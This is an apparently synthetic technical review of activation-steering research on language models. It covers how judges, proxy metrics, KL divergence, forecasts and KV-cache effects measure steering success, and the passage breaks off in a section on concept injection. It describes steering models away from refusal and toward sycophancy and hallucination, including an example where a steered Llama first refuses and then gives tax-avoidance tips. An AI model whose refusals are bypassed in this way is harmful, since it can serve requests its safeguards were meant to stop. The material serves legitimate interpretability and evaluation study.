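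The two judges ranked the texts similarly, but Gemini gave higher scores than GPT-4o-mini. Their scores correlated at 0.84 across 72 combinations of model, concept, vector and method, but Gemini's averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.23. It rose to 0.85 after Jafari and colleagues rescaled the two judges' scores to have the same mean and spread.

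They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 and describe it as absolute agreement, but it comes from the formula for consistency, $(F-1)/(F+1)$ with $F = 8.02$, which ignores a constant gap between judges. The judges therefore agree fairly well on which steering worked better, but a rule such as "a score above 0.3 is a success" would give very different results for each judge. No people rated the texts, so any mistake that both judges make counts as agreement.

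### A proxy that collapsed on the next dataset

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) document in unusual detail a case where a proxy measurement fails. An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features contribute to a particular output. Birardi and Paulo group these features by concept, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and test the groups by swapping one answer for another in Gemma-2-2B.

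For example, the model normally completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To change this to "Sacramento", they suppress the features labelled with Texas concepts and amplify those labelled with California concepts. Their controls use the same number of features in the same layers, drawn at random from outside the concept groups.

An early version of the analysis relied on target recovery, which is whether the new answer's logit rises above its own unsteered value at any position in the continuation. Birardi and Paulo computed it for swaps in which both answers' logits fell at the first position but the new answer still overtook the old one. On US capitals, target recovery occurred in 92% of these swaps with labelled features and 29% with random ones. On a dataset of books and their authors, the figures were 92% and 89%.

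The table compares this result with three other measures, which cover all swaps at the default strength. The margin is the new answer's largest lead over the best competing answer in the dataset.

| Measure | Capitals, labelled | Capitals, random | Books, labelled | Books, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recovery | 92% | 29% | 92% | 89% |
| Old answer suppressed | 92.8% | 83.4% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
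| Mean margin (logits) | +2.86 | −2.31 | +6.70 | −0.73 |
| New answer appears in the text | 31.4% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Birardi and Paulo attribute the collapse to the books dataset, which has few possible answers and authors with distinctive features. Almost any large disturbance therefore raises the new answer's logit at some point, and even a tiny rise at a single position counts as recovery. If a continuation has ten positions and a random intervention has an independent 3.4% chance of raising the logit at each, recovery occurs 29% of the time. With a 20% chance at each position, it occurs 89% of the time.

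On the books dataset, labelled features still changed the generated text more successfully than random features, although target recovery no longer detected the difference. When Birardi and Paulo chose the best combination of concept groups and strength for each swap, labelled features produced the new answer in 78% of cases. Random features never produced it, even with the best of three random sets and a similar search over strengths.

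Suppression of the old answer was an even worse proxy. In three of the four datasets, random features suppressed it more often than labelled features did. Producing the right replacement requires information about that replacement, but disrupting the computation behind the old answer does not.

Birardi and Paulo now prefer measures of size, such as the margin, to yes-or-no measures. The margin was higher for labelled features than for random ones in all four datasets. But it doesn't work for comparing datasets. Its average for labelled features was more than twice as high on books as on capitals, yet the new answer appeared about a fifth as often on books. One reason may be that the margin compares the new answer only with other answers in the dataset, so the new answer can be more likely than all of them and the model can still write something else.

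### KL as a veto

Birardi and Paulo also measured forward KL between the unsteered and steered predictions at the first new token. Seven of their 30 observations from the capitals dataset were successful swaps, and all seven were among the 19 with a KL below 12 nats.

They therefore treat a KL of 12 nats or more as a reason to reject an intervention as too disruptive. At 12 nats, the tokens that the unsteered model would write have become about 160,000 times less probable on (geometric) average. A KL below 12 nats does not indicate success, since only 37% of those observations were successful. Three of the 12 failures were correct answers that the scoring rule had missed, for example because the model wrote "St. Paul" instead of "Saint Paul". Counting them as successes would raise the success rate to 53%.

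In one failed swap, from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a Kansas city, instead of the capital, Topeka. KL divergence can't distinguish this error from a correct swap.

Even the veto needs testing on new data. If the seven successes had been scattered at random among the 30 observations, all of them would have fallen in the lower 19 about 2.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Birardi and Paulo chose the threshold from the same observations, which probably include the same swaps at several strengths. The threshold is also irrelevant to most KL-matched experiments, where the budgets were around 0.1 nats or lower.

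The veto can still save some work in a search for a usable strength. For a swap from Kansas to Oklahoma, KL followed the line $8.28 + 0.318M$, where $M$ is the amplification strength. The line reaches 12 nats at a strength of 11.7, so the procedure tries 80% of that, rounded down to 9. If the line starts above 12 nats, as it did for Hawaii to Oklahoma, the procedure abandons the swap. In the wider search for better strengths, however, 93% of the additional successes came from a coarse grid that did not use KL.

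In a 2024 comment on 800 steering vectors for "write code", the author found the KL plots misleading for some of the vectors. One comment is weak evidence, but the problem is easy to understand, because any unexpected text can give a high KL, whether or not it is code.

### The geometry of the training activations

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for predictors of steering success in the activations used to build a vector. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions. One question, an example from Braun's thesis, offers a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week, and the target behaviour is choosing the ten dollars.

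They built each vector from 250 questions and measured how much it changed the logit difference on 500 others. They tested two predictors: directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, and class separation, which they measured by the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

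Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two groups' average positions along the vector, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. A gap of 10 units between the averages gives a $d'$ of 5 if both groups have a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.5 if it is 20.

Datasets with higher directional agreement or a higher $d'$ had larger average gains in the logit difference and fewer samples that steering moved away from the target behaviour. Across all the datasets, steering lowered the logit difference in about a third of samples, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

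Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no prompt type clearly outperformed the others. Two vectors can therefore point in very different directions and still work about equally well on average.

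Part of the link between directional agreement and the size of the effect may come from the length of the vectors. If every activation difference has length 1, the length of their average is exactly equal to the average cosine:

$$\|v\| = \frac{v^\top v}{\|v\|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i^\top v}{\|v\|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, v)$$

An average cosine of 0.6 then gives a vector three times as long as an average cosine of 0.2. Braun and colleagues used a strength of 1 in most experiments, so datasets with scattered differences may have been steered more weakly. Comparing the vectors at equal KL divergence would help separate these explanations. Vector length is a less convincing explanation for the samples that moved the wrong way, because a longer vector enlarges a weak effect without reversing it.

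The outcome in these experiments, the logit difference, is itself a proxy and covers only a single answer token.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, scored free text and found no link between class separation and trait expression. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing and sycophancy to impersonating Marie Curie, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer expressed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and average trait expression was −0.045 ($R^2$ = 0.002), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. That rules out a strong linear relationship but not a modest one.

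This doesn't directly contradict the result for $d'$. Bas and Novak first describe their separation measure as a difference between activations, and later as a difference in trait expression between the positive and negative examples. Neither version divides the difference by the spread within each group, as $d'$ does. They also measure the outcome as the steered trait score, not the change from the unsteered score, so a behaviour the model already shows can score highly even if steering adds little.

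Steering strength could also hide a relationship between separation and steering success. Bas and Novak found that trait expression rises with strength up to a peak, then falls. If a larger separation gives a longer vector, the same multiplier produces stronger steering, possibly past the peak. An average that includes strengths past the peak could show no benefit from separation even if separation helps at the best strength.

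Their experiment with different amounts of training data illustrates another problem with raw separation. As they added examples, the separation shrank but steering improved. Random variation between examples can produce this pattern. If the true difference has length $m$ and the individual differences have total variance $s^2$ around it, then the average of $n$ differences has an expected squared length of

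$$m^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $m = 1$ and $s^2 = 100$, ten examples give a vector about 3.3 units long whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.30. A hundred examples give a better vector, which is only 1.4 units long but has a cosine of about 0.71.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Two studies tried to predict the side effects of steering without first steering the model. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, forecast changes in judged text. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, forecast changes in logits and internal features.

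Ong and colleagues first measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using a set of 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had working vectors for 47 to 52 of these behaviours, depending on the model. For each vector, they generated text at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every behaviour from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 generations per model. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

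Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, but this can't work for every pair because side effects can depend on which vector is applied, and cosine similarity doesn't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

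Cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity was not evidence of safety either.

Their own forecast uses between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered texts per model and has three steps:

1. For each behaviour $j$, they train a linear probe $r_j$ that estimates the judge's score from activations a few layers after the steering layer.
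2. They fit a matrix $W$ that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer.
3. For a steering vector $v_i$, they compute $(Wv_i)^\top r_j$. A positive value predicts more of behaviour $j$, and a negative value predicts less.

To test the forecast, they left out one steered behaviour at a time, predicted its side effects and computed their rank correlation with the measured ones. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The table gives the average correlations. The bottom three rows use information that is unavailable before steering.

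| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without $W$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the real activation change | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
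| Repeat measurement on other prompts | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

Whitening rescales the activation space so that directions with large natural variation don't dominate. The full forecast beats every method that needs no steered text, but it falls far short of the reliability of the measurements. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, since replacing $W$ with the real activation change clearly improved the forecast in only one model. A probe can recognise a behaviour in ordinary text without identifying the activations that cause it.

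Among the 10% of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it predicted the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast was less useful for finding the largest effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other steering vectors worked better, but this requires having already steered the model many times.

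All of these results depend on a judge model's ratings. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours that people checked. The forecast may therefore predict judge models' ratings better than human ratings.

Duan's study measures two outcomes for 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's effect on the logits in each context and its mean effect. Collateral is the number of later features that steering changes by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

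The predictors include how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly the direction affects the logits when passed straight through the unembedding. Duan compared them with two simple baselines, a feature's frequency and its typical activation strength. Averaged over eight outcomes, the rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.19 to 0.45 higher than with frequency alone and 0.18 to 0.39 higher than with activation strength alone.

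Duan then chose features predicted to be clean or messy and steered with them in new contexts. Asterisks mark differences with a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538* | 3.49 and 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803* | 0.682 and 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281* |

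Only GPT-2 small improved on both outcomes, and its collateral result was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. In Gemma, no set of predictors forecast absolute stability, and the features classed as clean were slightly less stable than those classed as messy. The best single predictor also differed between models. When Duan replaced Llama's feature dictionary with one four times as large, the predictions still beat the baselines, but choosing features by them now improved stability instead of collateral.

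Stability differed much more between models than between clean and messy features in the same model. It was about 0.2 in Llama and over 0.8 in Pythia, while selecting clean features raised it by at most 0.08. Neither outcome involves generated text, so a feature that Duan's method rates as clean could still have unwanted effects on behaviour.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Braun and colleagues built and tested their vectors on questions with the same format, and both their predictors and their score involved the answer token. Their geometric measures could therefore predict movement between two answer tokens without predicting changes in free text, which Bas and Novak scored. Answer-choice scores and free text also differed in Luo and colleagues' SteerCheck experiments, where the answer-choice score was better for the model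 whose free text hardly changed.

The studies also differ in what varies between their data points. Jafari and colleagues include many strengths for each vector, so a measurement can predict scores well by detecting ruined text. Suppose researchers test a set of vectors at a moderate strength, where the scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, and again at a strength that ruins the text, where every score is zero. A measurement that detects only the ruined text would explain about 93% of the variation in scores but would be useless for choosing between vectors at the moderate strength. Bas and Novak compare different behaviours, which are harder to predict.

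Controls also affect the conclusions. On the books dataset, the target recovery rate was 92%, but random features reached 89%. Without that control, the result would have looked like success. Jafari and colleagues did not test random directions, so some of their measurements may respond to any disturbance of the same size.

A relationship found in one setting may depend on details of that setting, such as the number of possible answers or the feature dictionary. Ong and colleagues hold out whole behaviours and Duan holds out features, so both test their predictions on new interventions. But both fit a separate predictor for each model, and none of these studies trained a predictor on one model family and tested it on another.

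## Experiments comparing forced outputs with free generation

Steering can raise an answer's score on a forced output without changing what the model writes when it generates freely. The text before the answer may differ between the two settings, the score may move too little to change the chosen token, or the steering vector may act on the letter that labels an answer instead of the answer's meaning. Strong steering can also make the text incoherent, and a model may return to its usual behaviour partway through a response.

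### An adapter that worked only on forced outputs

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. To steer it towards answering more questions correctly, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing what to add to its activations.

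Kirin trained an adapter, a small network that computes the vector to add, to raise the logit of the correct answer on forced outputs. The correct answer's lead grew on forced outputs, but the adapter had no effect in free generation.

The free-generation test covered only eight tasks. An adapter that corrected one task in ten would leave all eight unchanged 43% of the time, so the result rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

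Training on forced outputs may not be the only reason for the failure, because none of the other six methods worked consistently either. One was an adapter trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the complete output. The reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks with four answers each, the adapter succeeded in 23 of 48 answers (47.9%), compared with 22 (45.8%) for a random direction of the same size and 21 (43.8%) without steering.

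The timing of the intervention may also matter. Kirin added the vectors only at the last token of the prompt, and their effect lasted about 32 tokens. If the model reasons for 200 tokens before answering, little of that effect remains when it reaches the answer. An answer forced straight after the prompt would show the full effect.

The model's own reasoning can also settle the answer before the final answer line. Kirin audited 1,557 unsteered answers to logic questions and found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the statement is false", which puts "False" 8 logits ahead of "True". An adapter that raises "True" by 2 logits still leaves it 6 logits behind. After a forced text with more neutral reasoning, the same 2 logits might be enough to change the answer. Kirin did not test whether either explanation applies to the adapter.

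A larger experiment used 90 new questions with four answers each. Kirin trained small additions to the model's weights to associate adding a fixed direction with correct answers and subtracting it with incorrect ones. The training was off-policy, meaning the text did not come from the model as it stood during training. In free generation, adding the direction changed the success rate from 41.4% to 42.2%, with a 95% interval for the change of −3.6 to +5.0 points. The training itself lowered accuracy by 9.4 points when the direction was not applied.

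### Multiple-choice gains and free text

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), Pres, Ruis and colleagues argued that researchers should evaluate steering in contexts that match its intended use, which for a chatbot usually means open-ended questions. They also called for standardised comparisons and explicit baselines.

*How Far Can You Steer?* shows how much the test format can matter. Across its 109 settings, gains on the questions used to choose each layer and strength had a rank correlation of 0.945 with gains on new questions, and the average gain was almost the same on both sets.

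This correlation is between two sets of multiple-choice scores, so it shows that the gains carry over to new questions but not to free text. The same limit applies to a further test on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. The study applied its hallucination vectors, without adjusting them, to 150 two-option questions. The answers shifted as intended in seven of the eight combinations of model and steering direction, by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

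The open-ended test covers sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in the same four models, with 24 prompts per behaviour. Each model answered each prompt three times, once unsteered, once steered towards the behaviour and once steered away from it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the behaviour in each response from 0 to 4, without being shown which model produced the response or how that model was steered.

The last two columns of the table show the directional and shared effects. The directional effect is half the difference between the two steered scores. The shared effect is the average of the steered scores minus the unsteered score.

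| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards | Directional effect | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 | about 0 | about +0.22 |

Steering towards sycophancy increased it and steering against it reduced it, more clearly on questions about language-technology research than on political ones. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal did not increase it. Hallucination rose by about the same amount whether the steering was towards or against it.

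A general disturbance might produce the hallucination result, if any push away from the model's normal activations makes it less accurate. Control directions could test this, but the study used them only on multiple-choice questions. The split into two effects is also approximate, because the steering strengths towards and away from a behaviour can differ.

Hallucination steering worked on an unfamiliar multiple-choice dataset but failed in free text, which suggests that the response format matters more here than the particular questions. The evidence is limited because the study used few prompts and did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

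### The same behaviours in Llama 2

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* compares multiple-choice scores with free text for the same three behaviours. It reproduces the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues in Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three judge models scored 918 free responses from 0 to 10, and the study used the median of their scores. On 180 responses that people also scored, the correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores was 0.927.

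| Behaviour | Multiple-choice score | Change in free text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Fell by 0.48 | +1.11 | 0.57 to 1.75 |
| Refusal | Large gain | −0.13 | −0.54 to 0.18 |
| Hallucination | Gain | +1.60 | 0.84 to 2.44 |

The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic, but its multiple-choice score had the wrong sign, so a researcher who selected vectors by that score would have rejected it. For refusal, the researcher would have accepted a vector that did not have the intended effect on free text.

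Both studies found that steering towards refusal did not increase it in free text. Their hallucination results conflict less than they seem to. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering towards hallucination also increased it, by about 0.22 points, but steering away from hallucination failed because it increased it just as much. The steering would have appeared successful if it had been tested only towards hallucination.

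The studies also set different limits on response length. The Llama 2 responses stopped at 100 tokens, while *How Far Can You Steer?* allowed 2,056 and reran unfinished responses with a limit of 4,096. If steering affects the beginning of a response more than the rest, a short limit will make steering look more effective.

### Scores that follow the answer's letter

Steering can raise a multiple-choice score by favouring the letter of the wanted answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests this with NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer.

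In the training questions, A, B and C always mean taboo, normal and expected, so a vector that points from taboo to expected also points from "A" to "C". Reassigning the letters in the test questions separates the effect of an answer's meaning from the effect of its letter.

With the original letters, steering raised the log probability of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one by 4.63, averaged over four models and after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Across the five other ways of assigning letters to answers, the gain averaged only 0.29 for the answer with the wanted meaning, but 3.39 for the letter that had originally marked it.

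These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the letters and the meaning each contributed. Every letter stands for every meaning equally often across the six assignments, so averaging the meaning score over them cancels any pure preference for certain letters and leaves 1.0. Averaging the score for the original letters in the same way cancels the effect of meaning and leaves 3.6. The two sum to 4.6, almost exactly the measured gain, so nearly four fifths of the gain seems to come from the letters.

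Confusion about the new letters does not explain the pattern. Without steering, all four models classified the examples better than chance under every assignment. The pattern also held for the 309 pairs of examples that models answered correctly under all six assignments.

A larger set of tests changed the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. A vector that had favoured C also tended to favour Z or 3, wherever that option appeared in the list. The study therefore describes the vectors as following the answer's index, its place in the sequence of labels. The effect was much weaker with the new labels, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

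A small part of the steering vector produces most of this effect. For each model, the study finds 4 to 16 directions that account for most of the sensitivity of the letters' relative logits to changes in the activation. The part of the vector along those directions has 15.4% of its squared length but produces 96.3% of its effect on the original letters, while the rest produces 1.0%. The rest also hardly changes the meaning score, so removing the letter part does not leave a good vector for the meaning.

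The study also builds a vector directly from the gradients of the letters' logits. When scaled to the same length as the steering vector, this vector has nearly twice the steering vector's effect on the original letters. A vector designed only to favour a letter could therefore do very well on a multiple-choice test that always uses the same letters.

The letter information seems to enter when the model reads the answer options. Vectors built from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, had 98.3% less effect on the original letters. But they also had less than half the effect on the meaning, so recording the activations earlier only partly solves the problem.

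The problem varies by model and task. In the tests that also changed the labels and their order, Qwen followed the meaning more than the index, by 0.65. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen again followed the meaning, while the other three models followed the index. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset about social norms, the four models on average followed the meaning under every new assignment.

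Building the vectors with one fixed assignment of letters to answers makes the letter effect especially strong, and randomising the letters should remove most of it. *How Far Can You Steer?* scores answers by meaning, so a simple preference for one letter is unlikely to explain why hallucination steering failed there in free text.

Steering that follows the meaning can still fail to improve the model's judgement, because a vector could push the model towards "expected" for both the chef and the engineer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* measures how often the model gives the higher score to the situation where the behaviour is more acceptable. Steering moved the scores, but this accuracy was 0.17 to 1.48 percentage points lower than with random vectors across four answer formats, so steering did not help the model distinguish the situations.

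### Gains too small to change the answer

Under greedy decoding, a change in a token's logit affects the output only if it changes which token has the highest logit. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* counts steering as effective on a prompt when the logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. A shift of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two answers by 1.22, so an answer with 20% of their combined probability rises to 23%. A shift of this size changes the greedy choice only if the other answer's logit was less than 0.2 higher before steering.

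The same average gain can come from different numbers of changed answers. The mean gain of 0.124 in *How Far Can You Steer?* could come from every question moving from 30% to about 42%, which would change no greedy answers, or from one question in eight switching from 0% to 100%. The study's free-text test used greedy decoding, so its results could be very different in these two cases.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, even shifts of several logits rarely changed the answers. Counting changed answers alongside the average score would show whether steering shifts the logits enough to change an answer.

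Greedy decoding can also magnify small changes. When "Yes" and "No" are nearly tied as the opening of a reply, a tiny shift in their probabilities can switch which one the model picks, and the model may then write a completely different argument. A forced output that keeps the old opening shows the tiny shift but not the new argument.

### Strong steering and incoherent text

Raising the steering strength can push a score past the threshold, but it can also ruin the text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. These prompts responded only to extreme strengths such as 8, where the text often drifted off topic or became incoherent.

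The study reports no rate for these failures. Its table of coherence ratings covers average strengths between 3.0 and 4.2, where the ratings stay between 3.67 and 3.87 out of 5. The evidence about strength 8 is therefore mostly descriptive, but it is enough to show that choosing the strength with the most reliable logit shift would be a mistake.

A logit difference misses incoherence because it compares only two tokens. KL over the whole vocabulary can register changes in the probabilities of other tokens, but measuring it on a forced output doesn't show how mistakes accumulate. Suppose steering moves 1% of the probability at each position in a coherent text to tokens that would take the text off topic, and the unsteered model would almost never choose those tokens. Forward KL is then about 0.01 nats per token. The forced text never includes one of these tokens, so every prediction starts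 from a coherent context. In free generation, 87% of 200-token responses would include at least one.

*How Far Can You Steer?* found a related failure at strengths that had passed its benchmark checks. Llama 3.1's responses were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit on seven of 24 prompts when steering away from refusal and on five of 24 when steering towards hallucination. A multiple-choice test cannot reveal this problem because it uses only one prediction.

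The study removed these 12 prompts from the comparison, along with the matching responses under the other two conditions, so its free-text scores cover only cases where steering produced complete answers. Including the missing responses would not have reversed the result for steering away from refusal. Even if all seven missing steered responses had scored four points higher than their unsteered counterparts, the average refusal score would still have fallen slightly. However, nearly a third of the Llama responses in that condition never ended, which would probably matter more to a user.

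### Recovery during generation

A model can also go off topic and then return to the task. Researchers call this endogenous steering resistance if the steering vector is still active when the model returns. This differs from a single early intervention wearing off, as in Kirin's experiments, where the vector acted only at the last prompt token.

The outcome then depends on how often steering takes the text off topic and how often the model returns. A forced text that stays on topic provides information only about the first rate. In the example below, the text starts on topic and has a 1% chance of going off topic at each token. The table gives the probability that it is off topic after 10 and 200 tokens, for different chances of returning.

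| Chance of returning at each off-topic token | Off topic after 10 tokens | Off topic after 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 17% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 81% |
| 0% | 9.6% | 87% |

All four cases have the same KL on the on-topic forced text, and they are hard to distinguish after 10 tokens. After 200 tokens, the steered model is usually on topic in the first case and usually off topic in the last two.

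When a steered model returns to the topic, it may be counteracting the vector, or the off-topic text may be something after which any model would change course. A prefix control can separate these explanations. The researcher gives the same off-topic opening to the model with and without steering and lets both versions continue freely. If they return to the topic equally often, the opening text is enough to explain the recovery. If the steered version returns more often, the vector itself seems to trigger some of the recovery. If it returns less often, steering makes recovery harder.

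The steered and unsteered models need to continue from the same opening. If each continues from its own text, the steered model may start from a much stranger passage, which could itself cause a difference in recovery. The responses also need to be long enough to show a late recovery.

Even without steering, a model's early answer is not always its last. For 1,745 logic responses from Ouro-RLTT, Kirin compared correctness labels based on the first final answer with labels based on the last. The two labels disagreed in 77 cases, or 4.4%. Some of these may not be self-corrections, because the model often keeps writing after it has answered.

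A behavioural change can also appear after the opening words. In one example from *How Far Can You Steer?*, a user asks how to avoid paying taxes. When steered away from refusal, Llama 3.1 first says that it can't provide information on that, then gives tips on deductions and tax-efficient investments. The unsteered model only refuses. A score based on the opening words would count both responses as refusals. This example was selected for its contrast, so it does not show how often this happens.

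## Experiments on steering effects that remain when the text is fixed

Steering can affect a model's behaviour even after the researcher turns the steering off, and even if the conversation's text is the same as it would have been without steering. The effect persists through results the model computed earlier and stored. KL divergence on the same text can miss this effect completely, depending on how the researcher processes the text and where they measure. The probability of a single answer, such as "yes", can reveal the effect, but a general disturbance can also change that probability.

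### The key-value cache

Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. It compares the current position with the earlier keys to set the attention weights, then sums the earlier values using those weights. A token's keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them for every new token.

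Normally, the text and the model's weights determine the whole cache. If a researcher steers the model by adding a vector at layer $\ell$ while it processes a passage, the passage's keys and values change in the layers above $\ell$. Those entries stay in the cache after the researcher turns steering off, and later tokens still attend to them. To remove them, the researcher has to run the same text through the unsteered model and build a new cache.

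Steering can also target the cache directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cache once, instead of adding a vector throughout generation, to give small models the reasoning style of larger ones.

### A choice that depends on the cache

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether such stored changes affect a later choice. They built a vector for valence, or how positive or negative a state is, from short passages about states such as contentment and dread. The vector was the difference between the average activations for positive and negative passages. They then removed from it the ten directions along which activations for neutral passages vary most.

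In each session, the model wrote about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Berg and Kaiser steered it only during the turns about one of them, the conditioned zone. With steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. Their score is the choice margin, the log probability of the conditioned zone's name minus that of the other zone's name.

Steering can affect this margin through the text the model wrote or through the cache. Berg and Kaiser separated these two effects by combining different texts and caches.

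| Text about the conditioned zone | Cache used for the choice | What can affect the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Written with steering | Original, steered | Words and hidden state |
| Written with steering | Rebuilt without steering | Words only |
| Written without steering | Built with steering | Hidden state only |
| Written without steering | Built without steering | Neither |

In OLMo-2-32B, the main model, positive steering made the descriptions more positive. When the cache was rebuilt, those words alone raised the margin, and keeping the steered cache raised it further. The margin also rose steadily with steering strength in 160 sessions where the model had written all the text without steering, so the hidden state affects the margin independently of the text.

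In one published session, the margin in favour of the conditioned zone was 1.78 nats with the unsteered cache and 3.53 nats with the steered one. If the two zone names had nearly all the probability, the conditioned zone's share rose from 86% to 97%. The model chose that zone with either cache, so the stored change was measurable but did not alter the answer.

The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Its size was similar whether the text came from steered or unsteered generation. The two estimates differed detectably in only three models, by 11% to 16%.

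To test whether steering had simply made the conditioned zone's name easier to produce, Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid. A preference for the name would have raised the margin again, but the effect reversed in every model that had shown one with the original question. Most models could also repeat the earlier passages word for word about as well with steering as without it, although recall got worse in Gemma and Mistral.

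Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. They matched the valence vector's length, which is a less strict control than matching its KL. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow are a better test because they also carry meaning. In the five models with a robust effect, these vectors moved the choice less than valence did. Some lowered the margin in both directions, as if any steering made a zone less attractive.

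The geometry of a steering vector can reveal little about its effect. Berg and Kaiser ran the same transcripts through four versions of OLMo-2-32B from different training stages and added the same vector. The hidden-state effect was small in the base model and reached nearly its final size after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet valence vectors built separately from the base and final models had a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a researcher comparing only the vectors would have missed the change.

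Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that none of this establishes that the models feel anything. The models chose between arbitrary labels, so the effect may be weaker when other factors favour one option.

### Asking a model about an earlier injection

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used the cache to test whether a model can report that it has been steered. Researchers call this kind of steering concept injection because the vector represents a concept, such as love or bread. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers.

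The procedure keeps all the text fixed up to the answer:

1. The model processes a prewritten first turn while the researchers add a concept vector in layers 21 to 42.
2. They remove the vector but keep the cache.
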